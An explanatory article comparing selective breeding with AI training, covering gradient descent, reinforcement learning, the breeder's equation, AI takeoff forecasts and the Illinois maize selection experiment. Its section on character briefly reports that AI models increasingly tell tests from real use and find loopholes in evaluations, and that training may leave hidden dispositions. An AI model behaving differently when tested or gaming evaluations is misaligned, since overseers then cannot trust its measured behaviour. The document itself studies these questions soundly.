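# Selective breeding as a comparison for AI training

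## What selective breeding is and why it is compared with AI training

Selective breeding, or artificial selection, is the practice of choosing which animals or plants reproduce so that a wanted trait changes over the generations. Farmers and hobbyists produced dairy cows, racehorses, garden cabbages and fantail pigeons this way, most without any correct idea of how inheritance works. AI companies are in a somewhat similar position. They decide what a system should do well, use training to alter it until it does, and cannot fully explain how the resulting system works. Some writers on AI have therefore proposed breeding as a comparison for AI training, in place of the older comparisons to natural selection and ordinary engineering. They use it to argue about how fast AI will improve and whether a trained AI will have the character its makers wanted.

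### How breeding works

A round of breeding begins with measurement. A poultry breeder weighs every bird in a flock at the same age, mates the heaviest, raises the chicks and weighs those in turn. If some of the parents' advantage was hereditary, the chicks will on average outweigh the flock their parents came from, though usually by less than the parents did. Breeders can forecast the gain with a short equation. The measure they use to choose parents is the selection target, which could be a weight, an egg count or an index that combines several traits. Some breeders graded their animals elaborately long before anyone had such an equation. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin reported that sheep breeders in Saxony placed their merinos on a table and studied them as a connoisseur studies a picture. They did this three times, at intervals of months, marking and classing the sheep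 each time, to choose the very best for breeding.

Breeders choose among heritable differences but do not design them. This variation is blind, meaning that it arises without regard to what the selector wants. In Darwin's phrase, "nature gives successive variations; man adds them up". He thought nobody would have tried to make a fantail before seeing a pigeon with a slightly unusual tail, and that the man who first kept such a bird never imagined what its descendants would become. Darwin (1868), in *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his book on domesticated animals and plants, added that people cause variation unintentionally when they expose organisms to new conditions or cross existing breeds. Useful variants appear only occasionally, so the size of the stock matters a good deal. Nurserymen with large stocks of one plant got new varieties more often than amateurs did, and one writer whom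 Darwin cites held that the sheep of parts of Yorkshire could never improve because poor people kept them in small lots.

Breeders today have some knowledge of the genes they select and some control over them. Plant breeders treat seed with radiation or chemicals to raise the mutation rate, which gives them more variants to choose from but little control over what the variants are. DNA markers add no variation but make selection more accurate. A breeder can estimate from a calf's DNA what it will pass on, years before the animal has a performance record. Gene editing gives the most control, since the breeder makes a particular change at a particular place in the genome. Making that one change is engineering, but it requires a gene whose effect is already known. Growth rate and crop yield usually depend on many genes, each with a small effect, so breeders still improve them mostly by choosing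 parents.

A breeder need not intend to change the breed. Darwin called selection methodical when someone sets out to modify a breed according to a standard fixed in advance. He called it unconscious when people keep their most valued animals and destroy the rest, with no thought of altering the breed. In one of his examples, a man who keeps pointers wants good dogs and breeds from his best ones, and over centuries this habit changes the pointer. Darwin acknowledged that there is no sharp line between the two kinds. He also described two flocks of Leicester sheep, both descended from the stock of the eighteenth-century breeder Robert Bakewell. Their owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, bred only from that stock for more than fifty years, yet the flocks came to look like two different varieties, which neither man had wanted or expected.

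The Leicester case is weaker evidence for unconscious selection than it looks, because two closed flocks will also drift apart by chance, and Darwin could not separate the two causes. The distinction between methodical and unconscious selection still applies to AI. A company selects methodically when it trains a chatbot towards a written standard. If it instead keeps whichever version its customers like best, with no settled view of what the chatbot should become, its selection is closer to the unconscious kind, like that of the man with the pointers.

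### How AI training works

A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input into a prediction through many layers of simple arithmetic. Programmers don't write the rules for doing this. The network learns from examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

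Suppose a language model receives the words "the farmer sheared the". It assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If the real text continues with "sheep" and the model gave that word a probability of 10 per cent, the usual measure of error (the loss) is minus the natural logarithm of 0.10, or about 2.3. At 50 per cent the loss would have been 0.69, and at complete certainty zero. The algorithm then works out the gradient, which is a list with one entry for every weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small way in the direction that lowers the loss:

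new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer sets. If the slope for some weight is 3 and η is 0.001, the weight falls by 0.003. Training applies the same rule to all the other weights at the same time, then moves on to the next batch of examples.

Gradient descent gives more specific feedback than breeding does. A breeder can weigh two birds to find out which is heavier, but this does not show which genes made it so. The gradient provides a separate correction for each of the network's weights, so gradient descent does not have to wait for a useful variant to appear by chance. However, each correction is calculated to reduce only the present error on the present examples. It does not predict what the network will be like a million steps later or show the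 developer what any weight is for.

Developers run this loop in stages, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out:

- Pretraining exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and gives it a broad base of knowledge.
- Fine-tuning trains it further on a chosen set of examples, to fit it to some use.
- Reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, going by human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, by a check on whether the answer is right.

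Reinforcement learning is the stage of AI training most like breeding. The model produces varied attempts, partly at random, which are then scored, and training makes the better-scoring kind more likely. The wider development process also resembles breeding, because developers typically alternate between post-training (everything after pretraining) and tests until a version meets their specification.

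### Between natural selection and engineering

| | Who sets the target? | Where does variation come from? | Does the maker understand the mechanism? | Can anyone forecast the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Nobody; survival and reproduction decide | Blind mutation and the reshuffling of genes | There is no maker | Sometimes over a few generations, hardly at all over the long run |
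| Selective breeding | The breeder | Mostly blind, with some help from crossing, induced mutation and gene editing | Very little for most of history; partly now | The selected trait fairly well, side effects poorly |
| Gradient training | The developer, through the data and the loss or reward | Random starting weights, then computed corrections; sampled attempts in reinforcement learning | The update rule, yes; the trained network, only in part | Average error fairly well, particular abilities poorly |
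| Engineering | The designer | The designer's own proposals | Mostly | Mostly, by calculation and test |

The case for a middle position depends largely on the column about understanding. Bakewell and others had already greatly modified the form of their cattle within their own lifetimes when Darwin wrote that the laws of inheritance were "quite unknown". So people can have a good deal of control over a result without knowing the mechanism that produces it. AI developers do know more than Victorian breeders did, because they wrote their update rule and can compute it exactly, while the breeders didn't even know the rule by which traits pass to offspring. But both groups lack an account of how changes in genes or weights lead to changes in behaviour.

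Selective breeding and AI training are more alike in how predictable their results are. Sir John Sebright, a celebrated pigeon breeder, used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but would need six for head and beak. This is a secondhand boast, but it gives a time for each trait. Breeders could also be surprised by other changes that came with the trait they wanted. Darwin lists hairless dogs with imperfect teeth and short-beaked pigeons with small feet, and concludes that anyone who keeps selecting for one peculiarity will almost certainly modify other parts of the animal unintentionally. AI developers also have trouble predicting what training will produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that a model's results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict its usefulness or risks after release.

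### The argument about pace

Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability a takeoff. A takeoff is continuous if it follows earlier trends, and discontinuous if it jumps ahead of them. A continuous takeoff can still be fast. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* uses world economic output as an example of a trend that is "continuous, but fast". Output over 10,000 years fits a single accelerating curve, although the industrial revolution seems sudden on the scale of millennia.

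Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. People who start from human evolution tend to expect a jump in AI ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, argued in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* that human brains are "effectively discontinuous" with those of chimpanzees, even though the two species share about 95 per cent of their genetic material and separated only a few million years ago. He guessed that improvements led to further improvements, with our ancestors getting better at modelling their own minds because they had got better at modelling others'. If a small biological change produced such a large gain in ability, AI might cross a similar threshold.

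*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, later qualified the argument. It grants that language or science may not work as a threshold for AI, because AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. It suggests that the human threshold may have been a mixture of many factors that each had to be good enough before they worked together, and that AI progress is likely to be choppy even if none of these parallels with human evolution holds.

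People who start from ordinary technology tend to expect steady gains. The research group AI Impacts takes this approach to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. It finds that a single advance seldom brings more than about ten years' worth of earlier progress at once, and it considers the default chance of a large jump quite low. It is not convinced by the arguments that AI is an exception, though it does not rule them out. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked at 37 technological trends and found ten events that each contributed more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. That frequency is probably higher than a fair sample would show, because AI Impacts had offered bounties to people who sent in discontinuities.

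Neither human evolution nor past technology fits AI very well. Human evolution is a single case that nobody measured while it happened, and nobody was selecting for intelligence. There are many technological trends with recorded figures, but the people behind them mostly understood what they were building. In some breeding programs, people selected for the same trait over many generations and recorded the results without knowing how the gains came about. These records allow a fairly direct check on one step in the argument. If they show steady gains, ignorance of the mechanism is not enough by itself to produce jumps. If they show frequent jumps, the baseline from ordinary technology may predict too few jumps for AI.

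Breeding records are not necessarily smooth. Darwin thought that some useful forms, such as the ancon sheep, had appeared in one step, although he attributed most improvement to the accumulation of differences too small for an untrained eye to see. A more serious limit of the comparison is that AI systems may contribute to AI research, whereas a heavier chicken does not help anyone breed the next one. A steady breeding record therefore cannot rule out AI progress accelerating because AI systems improve the process used to make them.

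### The argument about character

The comparison is also used to ask whether an AI will acquire the dispositions its makers select for. Natural selection is a discouraging precedent, because it favoured traits that left more descendants, yet the humans it produced invented contraception to avoid having children. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats the two questions separately in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Under one heading he disputes Yudkowsky's use of primate evolution to predict sharp gains in capability, and under another he calls animal breeding a better analogy than natural selection because developers can deliberately shape what they train.

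Even deliberate shaping depends on what the shaper can observe. Darwin remarked that people can hardly select for any deviation that is not externally visible, and that they rarely care about what is internal. He was writing about organs, but the point also applies to temperament, since a breeder who wants a friendly animal has to go by how it behaves. AI training likewise scores outputs. If two different dispositions would lead to the same outputs on every training example, they get the same score, and the developer finds out which one the model has only when circumstances change. Tests before release are of limited help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations.

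The two uses also need different evidence. Judging pace requires a long series of measurements of one trait, such as a century of crop yields. To judge character, we need to see how the animals or models behave outside the conditions in which people selected them, and a few generations may be enough to learn something. Breeding could be a good guide on one question and a poor one on the other. For example, gradient descent might change a model far faster than anyone can change a herd, but still leave the same gap between the behaviour that scored well and the disposition behind it.

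## How breeders forecast the result of selection

Breeders forecast the gain from a round of selection with the breeder's equation. Walsh and Lynch (2018), in *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, trace parts of it to the statistician Karl Pearson in 1903 and credit the animal breeder Jay Lush with popularising it in 1937. Nobody then knew what genes were made of, but to use the equation a breeder needs only measurements of the trait and a record of which animals are related. The equation is useful for the argument about pace because it shows how much of selection's outcome people can predict without understanding the mechanism.

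### The breeder's equation

Imagine a graph with one point for each family of sheep. The horizontal axis gives the average weight of the two parents (the midparent) and the vertical axis gives the adult weight of their offspring. The straight line that best fits the points is:

offspring = μ + b × (midparent − μ) + e

Here μ is the flock's mean weight, b is the slope of the line, and e is the scatter of individual offspring around the line, which averages zero. If the breeder mates only the heavier sheep, we can average both sides of the equation over the chosen pairs, and e drops out. The average of (midparent − μ) is S, the amount by which the chosen parents' mean exceeds the flock's. The offspring's mean minus μ is the response, R, so R = b × S.

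The slope turns out to be the heritability, h². An animal's breeding value is the part of its genetic merit that it passes on, as judged by the average performance of its offspring. Breeding values vary across the flock with a variance of σ²A, while the weights themselves vary with a larger variance, σ²P, because feed, illness and luck also affect them. Each parent contributes half of an offspring's genes, so the covariance between midparent and offspring is σ²A/2. Averaging two unrelated parents also halves the variance of the weights, to σ²P/2. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance divided by the variance along the horizontal axis:

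b = (σ²A/2) ÷ (σ²P/2) = σ²A/σ²P = h²

This gives the breeder's equation, R = h²S. It holds if the points follow a straight line, the animals mate at random and relatives do not resemble each other for non-genetic reasons, such as sharing a good pasture.

For example, a breeder might keep the best 10 per cent of each sex from a flock in which a trait has a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.4. If the trait follows a bell curve, the selected animals average about 1.755 standard deviations above the flock mean. The selection differential, S, is therefore about 17.6, and the response, R, is 0.4 × 17.6, or about 7. The parents average about 117.6 and their offspring about 107. The 10.6 units that the offspring did not inherit came from good rearing, luck and gene combinations that parents do not pass on intact.

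The 1.755 is the selection intensity, i, which is S measured in standard deviations. It rises slowly as the breeder keeps a smaller share. Keeping the top quarter gives 1.27 and keeping the top twentieth gives 2.06, so a breeder who cuts the share kept from 10 to 5 per cent gains only about 17 per cent more.

Actual herds rarely reach these intensities in both sexes. In a long experiment on Scottish Blackface sheep, the breeders kept about 10 per cent of the young males but 70 per cent of the females, since a flock needs far more ewes than rams (Thompson and Atkins, 1994, *Sources of information for estimating heritability from selection experiments*). Those proportions give an average intensity of about 1.13, which would cut the gain in the example from 7 units to 4.5. Unequal fertility can reduce the gain further. In an example from Walsh and Lynch, the equation gives a gain of 2.1 if all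 parents count equally. But the best parent leaves only one offspring and the two worst leave five each, so weighting the parents by their number of offspring lowers the expected gain to 1.41.

### Gain per year

A breeder usually wants to know the gain per year, and generations differ in length. Since h²σP equals hσA, the response can also take the form i × h × σA. In this version h is the correlation between an animal's own measurement and its breeding value. Other kinds of evidence about breeding value have their own correlations with it, so the general formula replaces h with an accuracy, r, and divides by the generation interval, L:

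gain per year = i × r × σA / L

L is the average age of the parents when their offspring are born. In the example, σA is 6.32 and r is 0.632, which again gives a gain of 7 units a generation. If L is two years, the flock gains 3.5 units a year.

Breeders can raise selection intensity by testing more candidates or using fewer parents. Artificial insemination reduces the number of males needed by letting each one sire far more offspring than natural mating would, and embryo transfer does something similar for females. However, using fewer parents increases inbreeding.

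Breeders' forecasts become more accurate with better evidence. Plant breeders can grow the same variety in several plots and places. Iowa State University's *Selection Response* (2021) describes this as a way to reduce the effect of local conditions on the comparison. Animal breeders can measure an animal repeatedly or measure its relatives. For example, they can assess a bull's genes for milk production from the milk his sisters and daughters produce. Most animal breeders now combine these records using a statistical method called BLUP (best linear unbiased prediction), which uses the pedigree to estimate every animal's breeding value at once.

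A shorter generation interval requires younger parents. Walsh and Lynch see little that a breeder can do to increase the fourth term, σA, apart from bringing in new stock.

Improving one term often makes another worse. Suppose a breeder can make 500 measurements and must keep 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once each allows an intensity of 1.75. If the breeder instead measures 100 animals five times each, half of them must be kept, and the intensity drops to 0.79. For a trait with a heritability of 0.1 and noisy measurements, the repeated measurements raise accuracy by about two-thirds, but the product of intensity and accuracy falls by a quarter.

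Waiting for offspring involves a similar trade-off. In another of Walsh and Lynch's examples, a breeder can choose sires on their own performance at 18 months or wait another year to see how their offspring perform. The trait has a heritability of 0.25, and the breeder selects equally hard either way. Compared with choosing at 18 months, waiting gives about half the yearly gain with two offspring per sire, the same gain with 12, and 1.5 times the gain with very many. Much of the formula's practical value lies in letting breeders compare plans this way before they spend money on a programme.

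### Changes in other traits

Selection on one trait can change another because many genes affect both, or because genes for the two lie close together on a chromosome and tend to pass to offspring together. The genetic correlation, rG, is the correlation between animals' breeding values for the two traits. If a breeder selects on trait X, the correlated response in trait Y is:

correlated response in Y = i × hX × rG × σA(Y)

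Here hX is the square root of X's heritability and σA(Y) is the additive genetic standard deviation of Y. Suppose the sheep in the example also have a fertility score with a σA of 3 and a genetic correlation of −0.3 with weight. Selection on weight alone would change fertility by 1.755 × 0.632 × (−0.3) × 3, or about −1 point a generation. Breeders also have a version of the equation for many traits at once, which resembles a step of gradient descent.

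This forecast requires the genetic correlation between traits, rG, because an ordinary correlation can also reflect the environment. Well-fed sheep may have both heavier bodies and glossier coats, but if no genetic differences link the two, breeding from heavy sheep will not make the coats glossier. Breeders can estimate rG by comparing parents with offspring, provided that relatives do not share an environment that affects both traits. For weight and fertility, they divide the covariance between parents' weight and offspring's fertility by the geometric mean of two other covariances, parents' weight with offspring's weight and parents' fertility with offspring's fertility. They can also estimate rG from families of half-siblings with different mothers. Both methods use an unselected population, so breeders can forecast side effects before selection starts.

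Forecasts of how selection on one trait will change another are often imprecise. In one selection experiment on larval weight, growth on a good diet and growth on a poor diet, treated as two traits, had an estimated genetic correlation of 0.60, with a standard error of 0.21. Two standard errors either way give a range of about 0.2 to 1, so the predicted side effect also varies by a factor of five. The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the number of traits. Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, counts 30 variances and covariances in a fairly simple model of four traits, and notes that few data sets are large enough to estimate many such quantities well.

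Breeders cannot forecast a trait that nobody has measured. The hairless dogs Darwin described had imperfect teeth, and a modern breeder could have predicted this only after recording both teeth and hair in related dogs. This is largely why breeders predict the trait they select for better than its side effects.

### Why a forecast needs no genes

In a paper on the correlation between relatives, the statistician Ronald Fisher showed how many genes obeying Mendel's laws, together with non-genetic influences, could make relatives resemble each other in a trait such as height. His infinitesimal model is the limiting case, with infinitely many unlinked genes that each have an infinitely small effect. These effects add together, so breeders can work with their sum and ignore the individual genes.

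A breeder can treat the variance of a trait with many genes as nearly constant for several generations, apart from some temporary effects of selection, because each gene's frequency changes very little. Suppose 1,000 genes of equal effect control the weight of the sheep, and the favourable variant of each makes up half the copies in the flock. To raise the mean by the 7 units in the example, selection has to raise each favourable variant only from 50 to about 51.2 per cent. The genetic variance hardly changes, so the next generation can respond almost as well as the first. If only ten genes controlled the trait, each favourable variant would have to go from 50 to about 62 per cent, and the variance would fall by about 6 per cent. Much longer experiments, such as the one on maize, are needed to find out whether the response ever runs out.

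Hill calls the infinitesimal model biologically unrealistic but practical. By the time he wrote, there was good evidence that many genes have small effects. Geneticists had found 44 common variants that affect human height, none of which explained more than 0.5 per cent of the variation between people, and together they explained only about 5 per cent. The model also does well over longer periods. Hill and a colleague compared the response to selection at generation 50 with the response in the first generation across various experiments. Models that included some genes of large effect fitted the data well, and an infinitesimal model with new mutations added fitted almost as well.

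If quite different sets of genes lead to nearly the same prediction, a correct prediction reveals little about which set the animals have. Using DNA has not changed this. *Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* (Johnsson, 2023) describes how breeders use large sets of DNA markers as a record of ancestry without assuming what the marked DNA does.

### Where forecasts fail

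Heritability describes one population in one environment, so the estimate behind any forecast may soon be out of date. Clayton and Robertson (1957) pointed out in *An experimental check on quantitative genetical theory II* that selection itself changes the gene frequencies on which the forecast's quantities depend. The change may be small over a few generations, but according to Walsh and Lynch, a breeder could predict it over many generations only by knowing the sizes and frequencies of the gene effects, and that knowledge is essentially unavailable.

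Some loss of variance appears after a single generation even if there are infinitely many genes. The chosen parents are all good, so their breeding values differ less than those of the whole flock, and the average merit of their families also differs less. The reshuffling of genes within each family restores part of the spread. Geneticists call this loss of variance the Bulmer effect. In the example, it cuts the gain from 7.0 units in the first generation to 6.1 in the second and 5.8 in the third, after which the gain settles at about 5.7. A breeder who multiplied the first gain by ten would expect 70 units after ten generations, but the model gives about 59. If selection stops, much of the variance returns as reshuffling breaks up the combinations of genes that selection favoured.

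Inbreeding causes a more lasting loss. A closed herd loses 1/(2N) of its additive variance each generation, where N is the effective number of parents (the number in an idealised herd that would lose variance at the same rate). With 25 effective parents, the loss is 2 per cent a generation, or about 18 per cent over ten. Having few parents also allows drift, which is random change in gene frequencies caused by chance in which variants pass to the offspring. Drift can push a line above or below its forecast.

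Dominance and interactions between genes cause other errors. If a gene with a large effect has a dominant variant, offspring may not fall on a straight line when plotted against their parents. Two groups of parents with the same average can then have offspring with different averages, depending on how varied the parents were. When a trait depends on particular combinations of genes, parents pass on some of those combinations and the offspring improve, but part of the gain disappears when later reshuffling breaks the combinations up. The resemblance between parents and offspring therefore overestimates the permanent response.

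A changed environment can hide a genetic gain or create the appearance of one. If feed improves while breeders are selecting for weight, the animals will grow heavier for both reasons. Experimenters therefore raise an unselected control line under the same conditions and measure the response to selection as the difference between the lines. A forecast can also fail because animals rank differently in different conditions. The best sheep on rich pasture, for example, may not be the best on poor hill land.

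Walsh and Lynch regard unnoticed selection on other traits as particularly troublesome. For example, a breeder may select for weight when the heaviest animals are also the least fertile. There is often no sign of this before an experiment begins, and sometimes the selected trait changes in the opposite direction from the one intended.

### How well forecasts have matched results

Experimenters check the equation by comparing two estimates of heritability. One comes from data on relatives in the population before selection. The other, the realised heritability, is the ratio R/S measured in the selected lines. If the forecast were perfect, the two would be equal.

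There was little early evidence on how well forecasts matched results. Clayton, Morris and Robertson (1957) tested short-term responses in *An experimental check on quantitative genetical theory I*, which Hill cites as a classic case of good agreement between the two. Sheldon (1963), however, found very few reports on farm animals that allowed a significant comparison. Some suggested reasonable agreement, but he considered the results inconclusive at best and perhaps open to the opposite interpretation.

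In 1988, Sheridan reviewed experiments in all animal species for which both starting and realised heritability had been estimated, and concluded that the two estimates did not agree strongly. Hill accepts that they often differed widely, but objects that Sheridan did not take enough account of sampling error in the forecasts or the responses. Thompson and Atkins report that James made a similar objection in 1990. They also consider a simple comparison naive, because selection and inbreeding reduce the variance in the selected lines. A realised heritability from several generations should therefore be somewhat below the starting value even when the theory is correct.

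Their own sheep data show how large the gap can be in a well-run experiment. From 1956 to 1974, breeders selected one line for long cannon bones (in the lower leg) relative to body weight and another for short ones, and kept a third line without selection. Comparing relatives in the unselected line gave a heritability estimate of 0.695 (standard error 0.028), while the divergence between the two selected lines gave 0.569 (standard error 0.024). A breeder who relied on the first figure would have forecast about a fifth more divergence than occurred.

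The experiments that allow a comparison give mixed results:

| Experiment | Forecast or starting estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon bone in sheep, 19 years of selection | Heritability of 0.695 | 0.569 from the divergence between lines |
| Larval weight on two diets, eight generations, four replicates | Heritability of 0.21 on the good diet and 0.19 on the poor one | Good agreement when selecting for large size on either diet |
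| Flowers of two *Dalechampia* species, four rounds of selection | A wide range for each response | Inside the range, but below the central forecast |
| Body size and maturity, with large, small and control lines | A response in both traits | Size responded too little; maturity moved the wrong way |

The larval experiment also shows how much the forecaster's estimate depends on which relatives are measured. On the good diet, the estimate was 0.21 from families with a common father but 0.97 from full siblings. The experimenters suspected dominance, which makes full siblings alike in ways that parents do not pass on. A forecast based on the full siblings would have been more than four times too high.

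For the flowers, Pelabon, Albertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative assessment of observed versus predicted responses to selection*, calculated how uncertain a forecast should be. The responses fell within the predicted ranges, but the ranges were so wide that this was a weak test. In a combined analysis, the responses were lower than predicted in both species and unequal in the two directions of selection. The researchers think drift is probably the main source of uncertainty in plant experiments of typical size. In the body-size experiment, however, *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* allowed for both drift and estimation error and still found no overlap between the predicted and observed changes in size.

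Responses in the two directions are often unequal, which is a problem because the equation gives the same size of response up or down for the same S. Hill reports that traits closely tied to reproduction generally fall faster under selection than they rise. *Are responses to artificial selection for reproductive fitness characters consistently asymmetrical* gives a reason to expect this. Natural selection has already made most of the helpful variants common, and the harmful ones that remain are mostly rare and wholly or partly hidden by dominance, so these traits have more room to fall than to rise.

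Other traits can respond more strongly to selection for an increase than for a decrease. In *Genetic segregation for male body coloration and female mate preference in the guppy*, three generations of selection raised the area of orange on male fish by 111 per cent in one line and lowered it by 16 per cent in the other. The realised heritabilities were 1.47 and 0.32. Heritability is a share of variance and cannot exceed 1, so the higher figure must include sampling error or some cause of change that the equation leaves out.

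Judging by these experiments, the equation usually gives a fair idea of the short-term change in the trait under selection, but errors of a fifth or more are unsurprising, and in several of the careful comparisons the trait changed less than forecast. Milocco and Salazar-Ciudad (2022) note in *A method to predict the response to directional selection* that earlier work found such errors to be systematic, in which case averaging more forecasts of the same kind would not remove them.

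Hill's group fitted the infinitesimal model to mouse experiments, with inconsistent results. The fit was rather poor for feed intake in one line and excellent in another line, whose body fat changed fourfold. Hill knew of no experiment on living animals that had formally tested the full modern procedure, from estimating the variances to predicting each animal's breeding value. Dairy breeders had nonetheless relied on it for more than thirty years, and their cows' milk yields rose in line with its predictions. They could also correct their estimates as new records came in each year, which a forecaster with only one set of starting measurements cannot do.

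## Maize selected for oil and protein since 1896

Breeders can learn how long a trait will keep responding to selection only by continuing to select for it. The University of Illinois began selecting maize for the composition of its kernels in 1896, and *Maize selection passes the century mark* calls this the longest continuous genetics experiment in higher plants. Dudley, who worked on the experiment for decades, reports in *From Means to QTL* (2007) that the breeders had completed 106 generations of selection for high oil and 105 for high protein by 2005.

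The breeders had commercial reasons both to raise and to lower the protein and oil content of maize, as Smith explained in *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (1908). Protein was the most expensive part of animal feed, but starch and glucose manufacturers wanted maize with less of it. Oil was the most valuable part of the grain by weight, but pigs fed on oily maize produced soft meat that sold badly abroad.

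### How the breeders chose ears

Cyril Hopkins, the agronomist who started the experiment, first had to find a way to measure a seed's composition without destroying it. His analyses showed that the kernels on one ear are nearly the same in composition, while ears of the same variety differ widely. He could therefore analyse a few rows of kernels from an ear and plant the rest.

Hopkins began with 163 sound ears of a local variety called Burr's White. Their oil content averaged 4.70 per cent and ranged from 3.84 to 6.02, while their protein content averaged 10.92 per cent and ranged from 8.25 to 13.87. He planted the 24 ears richest in protein in one plot and 12 of the poorest in another, and did the same for oil. These ears founded four lines: high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein.

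The breeders planted the seed from each ear in its own row and kept the plots away from other maize to keep out foreign pollen. After the harvest they analysed a sample of ears and planted seed from those with the most extreme oil or protein content. To protect yield, they soon began taking ears only from the most productive rows and then choosing among those on composition. For most of the experiment they kept about one ear in five.

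Weather also changes the composition of maize. In the drought of 1901, protein rose by 1.8 percentage points in the high-protein line, but it also rose in the low-protein line, so Smith judged progress by the gap between the two. The breeders also planted high- and low-protein seed together in the same hills. In 1899 they compared 137 pairs of ears from these hills, and the ear from high-protein seed contained more protein in all but ten pairs. The same test for oil had four exceptions in 85 pairs. The lines therefore already differed by heredity after three rounds of selection.

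### A century of results

The table gives the average composition of each line. The figures for the first ten generations are Smith's, those for the late 1940s come from *Illinois chemical strains*, and the rounded values for generation 100 come from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*.

| Line | 1896 | Generation 10 | About generation 50 | About generation 100 | Total change, in founding standard deviations |
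|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.70% | 7.37% | 15.4% | 20% | +37 |
| Low oil | 4.70% | 2.66% | 1.0% | 1% | −9 |
| High protein | 10.92% | 14.26% | 19.1% | 32% | +20 |
| Low protein | 10.92% | 8.64% | 5.5% | 4% | −7 |

The last column uses a calculation that Dudley reports from generation 61, when the high and low lines were 34 standard deviations of the founding population apart in oil and 19 apart in protein. One standard deviation is therefore about 0.41 percentage points of oil or 1.04 percentage points of protein. By generation 100 the gaps had grown to about 46 and 27 standard deviations. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* cites an expectation, based on mice and fruit flies, that selection will produce a gap of 10 to 20 standard deviations over 20 or 30 generations, after which the gap will stop growing. The maize totals are approximate. When Dudley's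 group grew several generations side by side, the latest had 22.4 per cent oil and 26.9 per cent protein.

Oil content in the high-oil line rose at a nearly steady rate, by 0.22 points a generation over the first nine generations and by 0.16 from generation 59 to 100. Protein changed less steadily. The gap between the protein lines widened by 0.56 points a generation over the first ten generations, by 0.14 over the next 18 and by 0.29 over the 22 after that. From generation 53 the breeders added nitrogen fertiliser, and the response in the high-protein line rose from 0.14 to 0.26 points a generation. Dudley suggests that some genetic variants could raise protein only once the plants had enough nitrogen.

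In the tenth generation, the gap between the oil lines stopped growing and the gap between the protein lines shrank slightly. A forecaster could easily have concluded that the lines had reached their limits, but Smith thought that would be rash, and both gaps later grew much wider.

The gain in oil stayed steady even though realised heritability in the high-oil line fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. By the breeder's equation, the chosen ears must have exceeded their crop's average by about 0.4 points at first and by about 2 points later. This was possible because ears in the high lines became more varied as their average rose, while those in the low lines became less varied. After 28 generations, another Illinois breeder, Winter, used this difference to predict that the high lines could keep rising and that the low lines were approaching a limit.

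### Why the low lines stopped

Neither the low-oil nor the low-protein line made any progress after generation 76. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this to the difficulty of measuring oil levels so close to zero and, for protein, to physiology. Hill presumes that the low-protein line had reached the minimum protein a viable seed needs.

The low lines had not run out of genetic differences. Dudley and a colleague, Lambert, found significant genetic variance for both traits in all four lines at generation 65. Reverse selection gives more direct evidence. After 48 generations, the breeders began choosing low-oil ears within the high-oil line and high-oil ears within the low-oil line, and did the same for protein. After two rounds, three of the four reversed lines had begun to move back, while the reversed low-oil line had hardly changed. After about 20 rounds, all four had moved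 significantly. The breeders also began selecting part of the reversed high-oil line for high oil again after seven generations, and its oil content was still rising when the main experiment reached generation 100.

### Robertson's theory of limits

The geneticist Alan Robertson worked out when selection should stop. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, starts from drift, which sooner or later leaves one variant of each gene fixed, meaning that every copy in the population is the same. Selection makes the favourable variant more likely to win, but does not guarantee it. If the effects of the gene's two copies simply add, the chance that the favourable variant becomes fixed is:

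u = (1 − e^(−2Nsq)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)), where s = i × a/σ

Here q is the variant's starting frequency, N is the effective number of parents, i is the selection intensity, a is the difference in the trait between individuals with two copies of the variant and those with none, and σ is the trait's standard deviation.

Suppose a favourable variant makes up a fifth of the copies at the start and *a* is one-twentieth of a standard deviation. A breeder who keeps the best fifth has a selection intensity of 1.40, so *s* is 0.07. The variant then has a 46 per cent chance of becoming fixed with 20 effective parents, and a 94 per cent chance with 100. Without selection the chance would be 20 per cent, whatever the number of parents. A small programme therefore permanently loses many useful variants of small effect.

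The formula leads to a simple estimate of the total gain. When selection on each gene is weak, the gain shrinks by 1/(2N) each generation, in step with the variance lost to inbreeding. If the first generation's gain is R₁, the total is:

R₁ × [1 + (1 − 1/2N) + (1 − 1/2N)² + …] = 2N × R₁

Half of this total gain comes within about 1.4N generations. If the favourable variants start out rare, the total can approach 4N times the first gain, but the halfway point should come no later. Robertson also showed that, for a fixed number of animals measured, the limit is highest if the breeder keeps half of them. A breeder who keeps only the best tenth gains faster at first but loses more variants.

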